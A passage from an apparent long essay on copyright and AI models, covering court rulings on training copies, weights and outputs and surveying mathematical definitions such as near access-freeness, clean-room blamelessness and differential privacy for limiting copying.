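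Copyright also permits some copying from works it still protects, and Elkin-Koren and colleagues list very short quotations, parody, and fair uses such as learning and research. A student who asks for one sentence of a novel to analyse needs the exact wording, so "never reproduce" is too strong a rule even for novels.

In all these cases copyright law at most permits an exact copy but doesn't require one, so a model that misquotes a sonnet doesn't infringe. A specification therefore needs a separate instruction telling the model to reproduce the text exactly or admit that it can't. It should also record the version of the text, since an exact copy of a repealed statute could mislead a reader more than an obvious error. Training a model not to reproduce text can also weaken its ability to quote legitimately, so these texts need their own tests.

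### An author's style

The invented novelist writes of a widow who hides letters in a flour bin because "grief, like weevils, would show itself when she baked." A model might learn the novelist's habit of describing strong feelings as household problems and write, "Her father's temper went into the jam each August, and by Christmas it had set." The new sentence takes no character, plot or phrase from the novel, so copyright does not restrict it. Yet the novelist might resent a thousand such sentences more than one copied line.

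There is good reason to leave style free, since writers learn by imitation and owning a style could stop others from working in a whole genre. But the law developed around human imitators, who need time to learn a style and can write only so many books. A model can supply imitations on request to anyone who might otherwise have bought the original. Whether the copyright line is wrong here depends on what the specification is for. The line accurately describes the usual legal position, but it doesn't give many authors the protection they want.

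Filtering the training data is unlikely to work well for protecting an author's style. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. Style looks more like a tendency, since it runs through an author's whole work and overlaps with other people's. A developer could instead protect style by having the model decline requests to imitate named living authors, which would limit the use of the style without removing it from the weights.

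### Two axes

A defender of the copyright line can accept nearly all of this and reply that copyright was only meant to cover one part of the specification, the treatment of wording, and that other laws can govern the treatment of ideas and facts. Warren and Brandeis argued similarly in *The Right to Privacy* in 1890 that "political, social, and economic changes entail the recognition of new rights". For Mr Hollis, medical confidentiality and data protection law already provide much of what copyright lacks. Nissenbaum reports that US rules on health and financial information contain all five of her parameters. Mireshghallah and Li describe GoldCoin, a project that trained models on invented court cases based on privacy statutes and improved their accuracy at judging privacy questions by 8 to 23%.

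The reply works well for privacy and for most exact texts. It is weaker for dangerous know-how, because much of the relevant science has been lawfully published, and it is of little help with style. In both areas, a developer would have to make policy choices without a statute to follow.

The two axes also need different tests. Some have proposed differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training item can affect a model, as a standard for copyright. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that it would restrict too much, because copyright allows a work to influence later writing through its ideas. It could also restrict too little, because a model that never trained on a novel might still learn the novel's protected sentences from another text that quotes them.

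Once the axes are separated, each of the four sample texts needs a different combination. Dangerous know-how would follow the same row as the letter, with the detailed method replacing the patient's identity.

| Sample text | Ideas and facts | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| News report | Learn and pass on freely | Rephrase by default; quote briefly when asked |
| Novel passage | Learn themes and technique; do not closely retell the distinctive details | Do not reproduce, apart from short quotations |
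| Software licence | Learn and explain freely | Reproduce exactly, or admit that an exact copy is not available |
| Medical letter | Learn the general medicine; keep nothing that identifies the patient | Never reproduce |

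## Where courts apply the line: training copies, weights or outputs

A developer who adopts a rule such as "do not reproduce" still has to decide whether it applies to the training copies, the weights or the outputs. Courts have now ruled on all three, and the line between ideas and expression has mattered least for training copies. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending suits alleging infringement by generative AI, most of them over training.

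### Copies made for training

Training a model involves copying whole texts, including their wording, so asking whether the developer copied expression settles little. US developers instead rely on fair use, a defence under which a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Courts call a use transformative if it has a new purpose or character, which helps the defendant.

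In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), three authors sued over the training of Anthropic's Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that the training was strongly transformative and was fair use. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the authors' books, but this did not change the result because the authors had not alleged that any infringing text reached a user, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

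But Alsup held that Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, even if the company later used some of them for training. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling on training.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over its Llama models. Memorisation played a small part here too. Even with prompts designed to extract training text, the experts could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of these authors' books. Chhabria rejected Meta's argument that it had wanted only the statistical relationships between words, because those relationships come from the authors' choice and ordering of words, which is expression.

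Chhabria's main concern was market dilution. A model trained on novels can help people produce thousands of competing novels, which may reduce sales of the originals even if none of them copies a protected sentence. Chhabria thought this harm would often defeat a fair use defence, but the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of it, so Meta won. Alsup had dismissed a similar complaint by comparing it to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria replied that no pupil could produce books nearly as fast as a model.

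Dilution makes the copyright line hard to use as a specification, because a model could learn only themes and techniques, print nothing protected, and still cause this harm. It might cause more of it than a model that recites, because readers would sooner buy a good new thriller than a garbled copy of an old one. Training methods that separate ideas from wording would not help, so the developer would have to license the books or leave them out. The argument against Chhabria's view is that copyright law is meant to encourage competition from writers who use unprotected ideas. His answer depends on scale, which future plaintiffs can try to prove.

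Neither ruling binds other courts. OpenAI relies on both in its New York litigation. In October 2026, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, filed a brief there arguing that this reliance is misplaced. The brief's table of authorities lists no appellate decision in either case.

### A search engine that wrote nothing

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a search engine to rival Westlaw. Westlaw is a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, whose editors attach headnotes, or short statements of each point of law, to court opinions. ROSS's search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from the opinions themselves, which nobody owns.

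According to the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from judicial opinions, rated from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The program learned from these pairs what a good answer looks like.

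ROSS's program generated no text of its own. It selected passages from about ten million opinions, so its answers never contained a headnote and would have passed any test for reproduced headnotes. The court still held that the use was not fair use, because ROSS had taken the headnotes to build a direct competitor for much the same purpose. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), called the use "minimally transformative at best". The trial judge had reached a similar conclusion the year before, which Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found puzzling because the judge accepted that the output did not replicate the headnotes.

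ROSS's own expert had described 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions, while the opinions behind them read quite differently. The trial judge compared the question, headnote and opinion in each case and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 headnotes. Resemblance between question and headnote alone would not have been enough, because both might have followed the opinion. Developers can use the same three-way comparison for any text that restates a public source, and count a match as copying only where the public source doesn't explain it.

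Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) reports that the contractor told its drafters not to copy the headnotes directly. This instruction resembles the "rephrase by default" that a developer might give a model, and the 2,243 headnotes show that it achieved little without a check on the results.

### Merger and the headnotes

ROSS also argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to deserve copyright. An example from the District of Delaware's trial ruling shows why the point is difficult. The Supreme Court wrote in *Feist* that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Westlaw's editor removed a few words and changed a few more, producing a headnote which states that the work "was independently created and has some minimal degree of creativity". The memo turns that headnote into a question.

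The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, rejected the defence of merger, which covers ideas that can be worded in very few ways. His reason, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), was that "there are many ways to express points of law". Mintz adds that, in his view, even headnotes that repeat an opinion verbatim could be original. According to the ABA Journal, he compared the editor to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing which marble to cut away. An editor who picks out one sentence likewise expresses an idea of what matters in the opinion.

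Two supporters of ROSS, Meeker and Cicerai, answered that a judge has already done the sculpting, and that writing headnotes is more like extracting facts. Project DisCo, a blog run by a technology trade group that also backed ROSS, summarises their brief. The sculpting comparison is also weak because an editor's view of what matters is an idea, which copyright does not protect.

The Third Circuit agreed with Bibas that the headnotes were original. Editors had to choose the legal issue, how much background to include and how to word it concisely, and the court found that these choices showed the small "creative spark" that the law requires. Authors Alliance (2025), a non-profit that favours wide access to knowledge, had filed a brief for ROSS. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), its commentator Dave Hansen objects that the court "gets merger wrong", and a caption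 there calls the three judges' reading of the doctrine "spectacularly wrong".

Facts recorded by the Third Circuit support the merger objection. Westlaw tells its editors to put accuracy first, generally follow the court's language and stay within 800 characters where possible. Two careful editors following these rules would often write nearly the same sentence. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) therefore argued that merger rules out copyright in single headnotes. Two editors might well choose different points from a long opinion, but that is a better reason to protect the whole collection, as *Feist* allows, than to protect each sentence in it.

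For now, a developer who labels short, accurate restatements as free to use under the merger doctrine takes a risk in the Third Circuit. It is safer to train on the public source than on someone else's summary of it. The ruling may not last. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that ROSS asked for until 3 November to seek a rehearing by the full court. ROSS has since filed the petition, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no decision on the request.

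The ruling's reach is also uncertain. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test almost immediately whether its reasoning applies to generative models.

Courts ruled for the developers that trained on novels and against the one that trained on headnotes, even though copyright protects novels much more strongly. The rulings depended on where the copies came from, what product the developer was building and how it might affect the market. A label that records how much expression a text contains doesn't record any of these factors.

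### Whether the weights contain a copy

Lemley and Cooper write that courts and litigants paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025. US judges had generally rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work, meaning an adaptation, of everything in its training data. They still have not decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart and appeared to disagree on that question.

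In the Munich case, GEMA, the society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which users could get from ChatGPT with simple prompts. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in the model's weights and in its answers. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that storing them as numerical values still counted as reproduction, because people could make them readable again.

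OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court held that the exception covers extracting information from a text but not retaining the text itself. Of these rulings, this one comes closest to the instruction "abstract, don't reproduce", and the court applied that distinction to the model's weights.

*Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided in London on 4 November, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, the photo agency Getty dropped its claim about outputs, and also its claim about training, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left the argument that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country in the form of the model. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that such a copy could be intangible, but held that the model was not a copy of Getty's photographs because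 it did not store them and never had.

These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court was considering memorised works, whereas the London case did not depend on any photograph extracted from the model. Both are first-instance decisions. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Munich judgment was open to appeal when issued. Lemley and Cooper's article, with citations checked as late as the end of August 2026, still relies on these first-instance judgments.

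Cooper and Grimmelmann reach the same result as the Munich court from the text of the US Copyright Act. The Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the aid of a machine. A disk that holds the weights is a material object, and whatever the weights hold is fixed because they persist from one use to the next. If the right prompt brings out a chapter, people can reproduce that chapter with the aid of the computer that runs the model. A compressed file of a novel is plainly a copy even though nobody can read the novel in its raw bytes, so weights can be a copy without being readable.

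Under this argument, a model is a copy only of the training works it has memorised. That copy does not necessarily infringe, since a court might still find fair use.

Haviv and colleagues object to treating the reconstruction of training text as proof of copying in the legal sense, because researchers did not design reconstruction methods to detect it. A successful reconstruction may reflect very common text, or a model's lawful ability to generalise. Haviv and colleagues would therefore have auditors examine outputs and estimate the risk that they infringe. This objection is convincing when the recovered text is a list of states or a proverb, but much less so when it is a whole novel, because neither common phrasing nor generalisation explains the recovery of 300 pages of *Harry Potter*. The remaining disagreement is over whether a text that sits in the weights but is never output should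 matter legally.

Lemley and Cooper think the statute and earlier cases are largely unhelpful, because copyright law has never had to deal with a store of information that might or might not yield the work. They predict that courts will take a functional approach and find a copy only if it is "straightforward to extract" the work in outputs. Both call this result unsatisfying as policy. Cooper also co-wrote the statutory argument, and Lemley discloses that he has represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, among others, though he was not working for any clients as of July 2026. The test would explain both European outcomes, since simple prompts produced the lyrics and nobody showed a similarly easy way to extract the photographs.

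"Straightforward" is hard to turn into a number. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. The chance of getting the whole passage in one try is $0.9^{50}$, or about 1 in 194. If $q$ is that chance, the probability of getting it at least once in $n$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

One user would need about 134 tries for an even chance of getting the passage. If a thousand users each try once, the chance that at least one of them gets it is over 99 per cent. Whether that makes extraction straightforward depends on whose effort a court counts. It also depends on the prompt, because a person who types in the previous page of the novel already has a copy of the book.

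If a model's weights are a copy of training works, everyone who downloads an open model makes another copy. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which for a model could mean retraining from the start. An output filter, which helped Anthropic in *Bartz*, does not remove a copy from the weights.

### Summaries that take too much

A model's output may also infringe copyright when it summarizes or adapts a work without reproducing its text. On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss the authors' claim about outputs. Their examples included a detailed ChatGPT summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to another of his books. Stein held that a reasonable jury could find such outputs substantially similar to the originals because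 they used Martin's plot, characters and setting.

The ruling follows from Learned Hand's series of abstractions, since a long summary of an intricate novel can copy protected expression without repeating a sentence. It also had a precedent in a 1993 Second Circuit decision, which held that a book infringed copyright by retelling episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in detail.

Critics have pointed out that the same reasoning could apply to Wikipedia's plot summaries. Stein did not have to address this because he was deciding only whether the claim could go forward, and he left fair use for later. A summary inside a review or study guide might have a defence that a standalone retelling lacks. By October 2026, the litigation had reached summary judgment, when a judge can decide claims without a trial, and the parties were arguing over fair use.

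Other rulings on outputs address the two extremes. Lemley and Cooper cite *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California judge dismissed the claim that every output of a model trained on protected books is an infringing adaptation. The Munich court, however, readily found infringement where song lyrics were reproduced nearly word for word, and it held OpenAI responsible rather than the users who typed the prompts.

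A rule for summaries might restrict a chapter-by-chapter account of the novel about Ida. If the account included the flour bin, the person who finds the letters and what Ida was baking that day, it would take much of what the novelist invented.

### What the writer has to specify

For training copies, the writer needs records more than rules of behaviour. The developer should record where it got each text, on what terms, and whether the planned product competes with that text. Testing the model afterwards cannot recover this information. Perfect model behaviour would not have excused Anthropic's pirated library, and a tester would have found no headnotes in the output of ROSS's program.

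A rule for the weights has to define what counts as extraction. It should specify how long a match must be, which prompts count, how many tries the tester gets and how much of the surrounding text the tester may supply. The tester should switch off any output filter, because anyone who downloads open weights can do the same. Texts that users need word for word, such as software licences, should be exempt.

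When checking outputs, the tester should look for close retellings as well as matching words, and should leave the filters on to see what a user would see. Since the Munich court held OpenAI responsible, the writer should assume that "the user asked for it" is no defence when the request was simple.

A developer that sells one model everywhere has to satisfy the strictest court on each point. At the end of 2026, the strictest courts are in Philadelphia for training copies that feed a competing product, in Munich for memorised text in the weights, and perhaps in New York for summaries, if Judge Stein's view holds up against the fair use arguments.

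## Turning the legal line into a rule a computer can apply

Judge Stein could read a ChatGPT summary and compare it with *A Game of Thrones*. A developer has to make similar comparisons across millions of training texts and even more outputs, which is practical only for a computer. Some researchers have proved limits on copying without answering the hardest legal question, which is where ideas end and expression begins. Others have tried to compute that boundary using program length, AI judges or word counts, but these methods have had little testing against the judgement of lawyers or courts.

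### Near access-freeness

To prove copying in the United States, a copyright owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar, so two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, based a mathematical definition on the access requirement. For each copyrighted work $C$, they imagine a "safe" model that never saw $C$ and require the real model to behave much like it.

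A model $p$ is *near access-free* with parameter $k$ if, for every work $C$, prompt $x$ and output $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

The parameter is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles how much likelier the real model may make an output. Let $V_C$ be the event that the output is substantially similar to $C$. Adding up the probabilities of all such outputs gives

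$$p(V_C \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(V_C \mid x)$$

Suppose a model that never saw the novel about Ida would write something substantially similar to it once in a trillion tries, a probability of $10^{-12}$. If $k$ is 10, the real model can be at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely to do so, which is about once in a billion. If $k$ is 20, the limit rises to about one in a million. If $k$ is 40, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Vyas and colleagues don't recommend one value of $k$, because the number of bits that makes up copyrightable content differs between, say, a poem and a picture.

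Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in half, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each. For every possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose that half the time each model outputs a text it has memorised, and otherwise both output the same ordinary prose. Neither model would output the other's memorised text, so taking the lower probability removes both texts and leaves the prose.

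The definition also gives a sensible result when a user pastes in a chapter and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print the chapter, so the real model may too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor. But they accept that the weights might still encode the entire training set, because the definition restricts only outputs. A near access-free model could therefore contain what the Munich court considered a copy.

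He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, made the idea practical for large language models. One pairing combined Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma 1.8B, a small model they trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, their method mixes the two models' predictions, giving the small model more weight when the large one would stray too far from it. A running budget limits the total difference, and it starts smaller if the large model seems to have memorised the prompt.

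He and colleagues tested the method on passages from 16 novels in copyright. Across six pairs of models, it removed up to 75% of the measured gap in copying between the large model and the safe one, while the text stayed nearly as fluent and factual as the large model's. Their measures counted only exact or nearly exact wording, so a close retelling would not have counted as copying. The main version of the method limits the average difference between the models rather than the largest one. Vyas and colleagues show that bounding copying then requires assuming that the difference rarely strays far from its average.

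### Reciting a work from its ideas alone

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model built by the two-halves method can still reproduce a work for a user who supplies only the work's ideas. The proof uses a deliberately bad training program that trains an ordinary model but also stores every work under a description of its ideas. When a prompt matches one of these descriptions, the model returns the stored work. Otherwise, it writes normally.

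Suppose only the first half of the data contains the novel about Ida, and no other work has the same ideas. When a user types in those ideas, the first model gives the novel a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of zero. The second model was not trained on the novel, but gives it a tiny probability, as it does any text. The lower of the two probabilities is therefore zero for everything except the novel. Rescaling turns the novel's tiny probability into 1, so the combined model prints the whole book. Cohen's example is Dr Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, which such a model could print when asked for rhyming advice about life.

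This doesn't contradict the bound, because the two-halves method guarantees a separate $k$ for each prompt, and for this prompt $k$ is enormous. A small $k$ that held for every prompt would prevent this failure, but Cohen's second theorem shows that it still wouldn't be enough, because the limit applies to each answer separately. If the safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip, a $k$ of only 0.1 allows the real model to give the correct bit of its training data 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats each question often enough and takes the majority answer can then reconstruct the whole training set.

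No developer would build either model on purpose, so the theorems expose gaps in the definition rather than likely failures. Cohen also describes an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked image generators that used a version of the Vyas method. They used a training image's original caption as the prompt. A single attempt produced an infringing picture 0.40% of the time, and choosing the closest match from many attempts raised the rate to 13.64%. Cohen treats the result as strong but not conclusive evidence because the version they tested differed from the original algorithm.

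The legal argument for near access-freeness is weaker than the mathematics. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, object that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, since the developer's model did have access to the work. Near access-freeness can still make similar outputs rare, but it doesn't give the developer a legal defence for those that occur.

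### Clean rooms and blameless users

Cohen's alternative borrows from clean-room design, a method companies use to make compatible products without copying. One team writes down what a product does, and another team, which has never seen the product, builds a new one from the description. Any resemblance then comes from independent creation. Altai's rewrite of its scheduling program followed much the same plan.

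The definition relies on two functions that stand for legal judgements. For any work $w$, $\mathrm{ideas}(w)$ gives its unprotected ideas, and $\mathrm{SubSim}(w)$ gives the set of all works substantially similar to it. Cohen assumes these functions exist and writes, "We never actually compute SubSim nor ideas." The theorems hold whatever the functions return, even if the only work similar to $w$ is $w$ itself. They therefore don't depend on settling disagreements between courts, but they also don't help a developer decide whether hiding letters in a flour bin is an idea or expression. If a developer counted only exact copies as similar, the proof wouldn't cover paraphrases.

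To test for copying of a particular work, Cohen imagines training a new model on the same data without that work or anything derived from it. The same user works with this clean-room model in the same way. Two numbers describe the risk.

- $\beta$ is the user's chance of copying in the clean room. If it is at most $\beta$ whichever work is removed, Cohen calls the user $\beta$-blameless.
- $\kappa$ is the limit on a blameless user's chance of copying with the real model. The training method passes if it keeps every such user within this limit.

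Someone who pastes in a chapter and asks for it back would copy in the clean room too, so the definition does not protect them. It does protect a children's author who owns *Green Eggs and Ham* but takes care to write an original story. The definition covers whatever the user produces after any number of prompts, and under mild assumptions it rules out training methods that let users copy a work by supplying only its ideas.

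### What differential privacy adds

Cohen then shows that differential privacy, the privacy technique that limits any one training item's influence, can meet this definition. Suppose two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ by a single item. A training method $M$ is differentially private with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

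A small $\varepsilon$ means that leaving out any one item would hardly change the probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually meet this limit by adding random noise during training. The limit holds whatever people later do with the model, even if they ask it a million questions.

If only one training item draws on the novel about Ida, the real dataset and the clean-room dataset differ by one item. A user's chance of copying the novel can then be at most about $e^\varepsilon$ times higher with the real model. This works only if no copyrighted work has contributed to more than one item. Cohen calls a dataset that meets this condition *golden*. Such a dataset could contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. Ordinary deduplication, which removes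 repeated passages, would not be enough, because a review that borrows the novel's protected expression would also count as an item that draws on the novel.

For a golden dataset that draws on $N$ copyrighted works, Cohen proves that the method is safe for any

$$\kappa \ge (e^{\varepsilon}N + 1)\beta + N\delta$$

Cohen gives an example with $\varepsilon = 5$ and $N = 200{,}000$. Ignoring $\delta$, the formula multiplies the clean-room risk by about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one-in-ten risk of copying, which requires a $\beta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. Stephen King might accept only one in a billion, which requires about $3 \times 10^{-17}$. The paper prints looser figures, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$, but they don't follow from its formula. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$, so on the corrected figures even the toast is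 borderline. The multiplier is probably too high, though, because it counts every work in the dataset as a risk to every user, even works that have nothing in common with what the user is writing.

Cohen calls making a golden dataset large enough to pretrain a general model "hopeless", though one of tens of thousands of items, enough for some fine-tuning, seems feasible but expensive. Cohen also acknowledges that nobody, including the users themselves, can check whether users are blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler policy, under which the model's provider pays for infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could determine this by examining the data, so this policy is probably the part of the proposal that a developer could adopt soonest.

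### Measuring similarity by program length

Scheffler and colleagues try to calculate the similarity that Cohen assumes. They ask how much easier it is to produce the alleged copy with the original to hand than without it. The plaintiff writes the shortest computer program they can that prints the alleged copy, $y$, using the original, $x$. The defendant writes a program that prints it without using the protected parts of the original. Both programs may use a shared background, $b$, which includes the unprotected parts of both works. If $K$ is the lowest possible cost of such a program, the similarity is

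$$K(y \mid b) - K(y \mid b, x)$$

The measure adds the program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time. Including running time penalizes very short programs that try every possible text until they find the right one.

Scheffler and colleagues cite an estimate of about 11.8 bits per English word, so writing out an exact copy of the 22-word sentence about Ida from scratch takes roughly 260 bits. A program that has the novel needs far fewer bits, only enough to find the sentence and copy it. Merger needs no separate rule, because if there are only eight sensible ways to state a fact, choosing one takes three bits, and having the original saves almost nothing.

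No algorithm can find the simplest program in every case, so Scheffler and colleagues turn the calculation into a contest between the two sides. A court still has to decide what goes into the background and how large a difference counts as infringement. Elkin-Koren and colleagues criticise the method for overlooking the distinction between ideas and expression. The criticism is a little unfair, because Scheffler and colleagues explicitly leave the court to draw that distinction. But this means the method can't sort training data by itself.

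They checked the framework by reasoning through six decided cases, including *Baker*, *Feist* and *Altai*, and found that it agreed with the court every time. This is weak evidence because they estimated the program lengths by argument and, for *Altai*, took the court's filtering as an input. The defendant also won on the relevant point in all six cases, so they don't show whether the method would recognise an infringing work.

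### Having a model act as the judge

Another approach gives the filtering to an AI model. In *CopyJudge* (2025), Liu, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text, to carry out the three *Altai* steps on pairs of pictures. The model first describes each picture's composition, theme, colours and other features. It then removes the features that are probably unprotectable, such as generic concepts and common patterns. Three copies of the model score the similarity of what remains, then read one another's reasons and revise their scores for up to five rounds. A fourth copy gives the final score.

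The largest test used 4,000 pairs of real and generated images that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or above as infringement. CopyJudge was right on 75.7% of the pairs, compared with 79.9% for a detector trained on similar data. The results of the weakest methods imply that about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing, so a program that always answered "not infringing" would have been right about 73% of the time.

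CopyJudge did much better on famous cartoon characters and artworks, with 91.7% and 93.3% accuracy, compared with 61.7% and 81.7% for the trained detector. But these two sets had only 120 generated images in total, and the researchers chose the infringing and non-infringing examples themselves.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the legal steps contributed. On 200 image pairs, adding abstraction and filtration to a plain request for a judgement raised accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5%. Showing the model human-scored examples raised it by the same amount. The human ratings measured how alike two pictures were, not whether the likeness lay in protected elements, so the experiment can't show whether the model filtered correctly. A fair test would need pairs that look alike only because of stock elements, and lawyers' decisions to compare with the model's.

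In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) built a judge of this kind for text under EU law. It scores pairs of texts on features such as plot, character and narrative voice, and separately checks for exceptions such as parody, quotation and stock elements. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literature, the similarity scores rose for every feature relevant to infringement, but the models' writing was already noticeably similar in style before this training. The raw score includes ordinary resemblance, so the useful figure, as with near access-freeness, is the increase over a model not trained on the books.

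Their judge also counts writing style towards infringement, whereas Vyas and colleagues treat style as free for anyone to use. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to validate the scores. They report that an older tool, AIStorySimilarity, correlated fairly well (0.72 to 0.85) with human ratings of plot and character, though those ratings, too, measured similarity rather than infringement.

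### Counting words

The simplest computable rule is a maximum length for exact copying. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a customary quotation limit of 300 words for books. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) repeats that figure and gives 50 words for magazine articles and chapters. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) objects that the 50-word limit has no basis in European copyright law. It instead takes a limit of 160 characters from a German law on platforms where users post content. Under certain conditions, that law presumes that copying up to this length is lawful. The paper's experiment treats anything longer as a violation, although longer copying only loses the presumption and may still be lawful.

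No single length limit sorts the sample texts correctly. The news report is 140 characters long and the passage from the novel is 122, so both pass all these tests. Any limit low enough to block the novel would also block the report, which is mostly fact. A full software licence might exceed a 300-word limit, though everyone may copy it.

Memorisation researchers set minimum match lengths for a different reason, to rule out coincidences. Cooper criticises a study for counting matches of only five words, but even a much longer match wouldn't show that the text contained protected expression.

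### Measuring how common an element is

A better use of statistics is to identify stock elements, since courts filter out whatever is standard in a genre. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (2024) observes that generative models favour patterns that are frequent in their training data. GPT-2, an early language model, tends to supply the usual ending when given all but the last word of an idiom such as "play it by ear". The paper suggests that courts could use this tendency to measure how generic an element is and set the scope of protection accordingly. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) proposes a similar method for pictures, sampling many images from a model to estimate how distinctive a given work is, on the principle that more original works get broader protection.

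Frequency can make a phrase seem either more or less protectable than it is. For example, a famous line may be common only because thousands of people have copied it. Elkin-Koren and colleagues note that even a phrase as short as "E.T. Phone Home" can be protected if it captures the heart of a work, yet a model would probably rate it as highly predictable. A developer could reduce this error by measuring predictability with a model that never saw the work or its copies.

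The opposite error occurs with unusual facts. "Calder Street" and "two steel girders" would be surprising to a model that had never seen the news report, but they are still facts that anyone may repeat. The developer could give the model those facts first and measure only how surprising the wording is. The report would then look fairly predictable, unlike the sentence about grief and weevils. But somebody would have to list the facts beforehand, which is what the $\mathrm{ideas}$ function is meant to do, and Cohen never computes it.

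### Too strict and too lenient

Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that near access-freeness, like differential privacy, restricts both too much and too little. They use court cases to show how it restricts too much. In *Nash v. CBS*, a court let the broadcaster draw heavily on an author's theories and evidence about the gangster John Dillinger because it treated them as facts. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the Supreme Court allowed the rap group 2 Live Crew to borrow substantially from "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody. A rule that kept a model from being influenced by these sources would block lawful writing.

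The same methods can also be too lenient. Andy Warhol made a series of portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. If only the photograph is removed from the training data, a "safe" model could still learn Goldsmith's protected expression from Warhol's portraits.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that using a safe model that has learned only the ideas of the novel about Ida would not fix the strictness, because the real model must also stay close to the safe models for every other work. If one of those models has learned nothing from the novel, it will rarely produce text that draws on the novel's ideas, and the real model will have to avoid such text too. They suggest using computers to measure how original particular elements are, to inform a court's decision rather than replace it.

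Cohen accepts both criticisms but denies trying to reduce copyright to privacy. No formula will match the law exactly, Cohen writes, so "we must choose how to err". Cohen wants a condition sufficient to prevent copying. Later work can relax a condition that is too strict, but one that is too lenient fails at its only purpose. The golden dataset is meant to address the leniency, since it would exclude Warhol's portraits if Goldsmith's photograph were already present.

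That is a good answer for a user who fears a lawsuit, but less satisfactory for a developer whose specification also requires the model to learn ideas and facts. Differential privacy doesn't ensure that a model learns anything, since a training program that ignored its data and always returned the same useless model would satisfy it perfectly.

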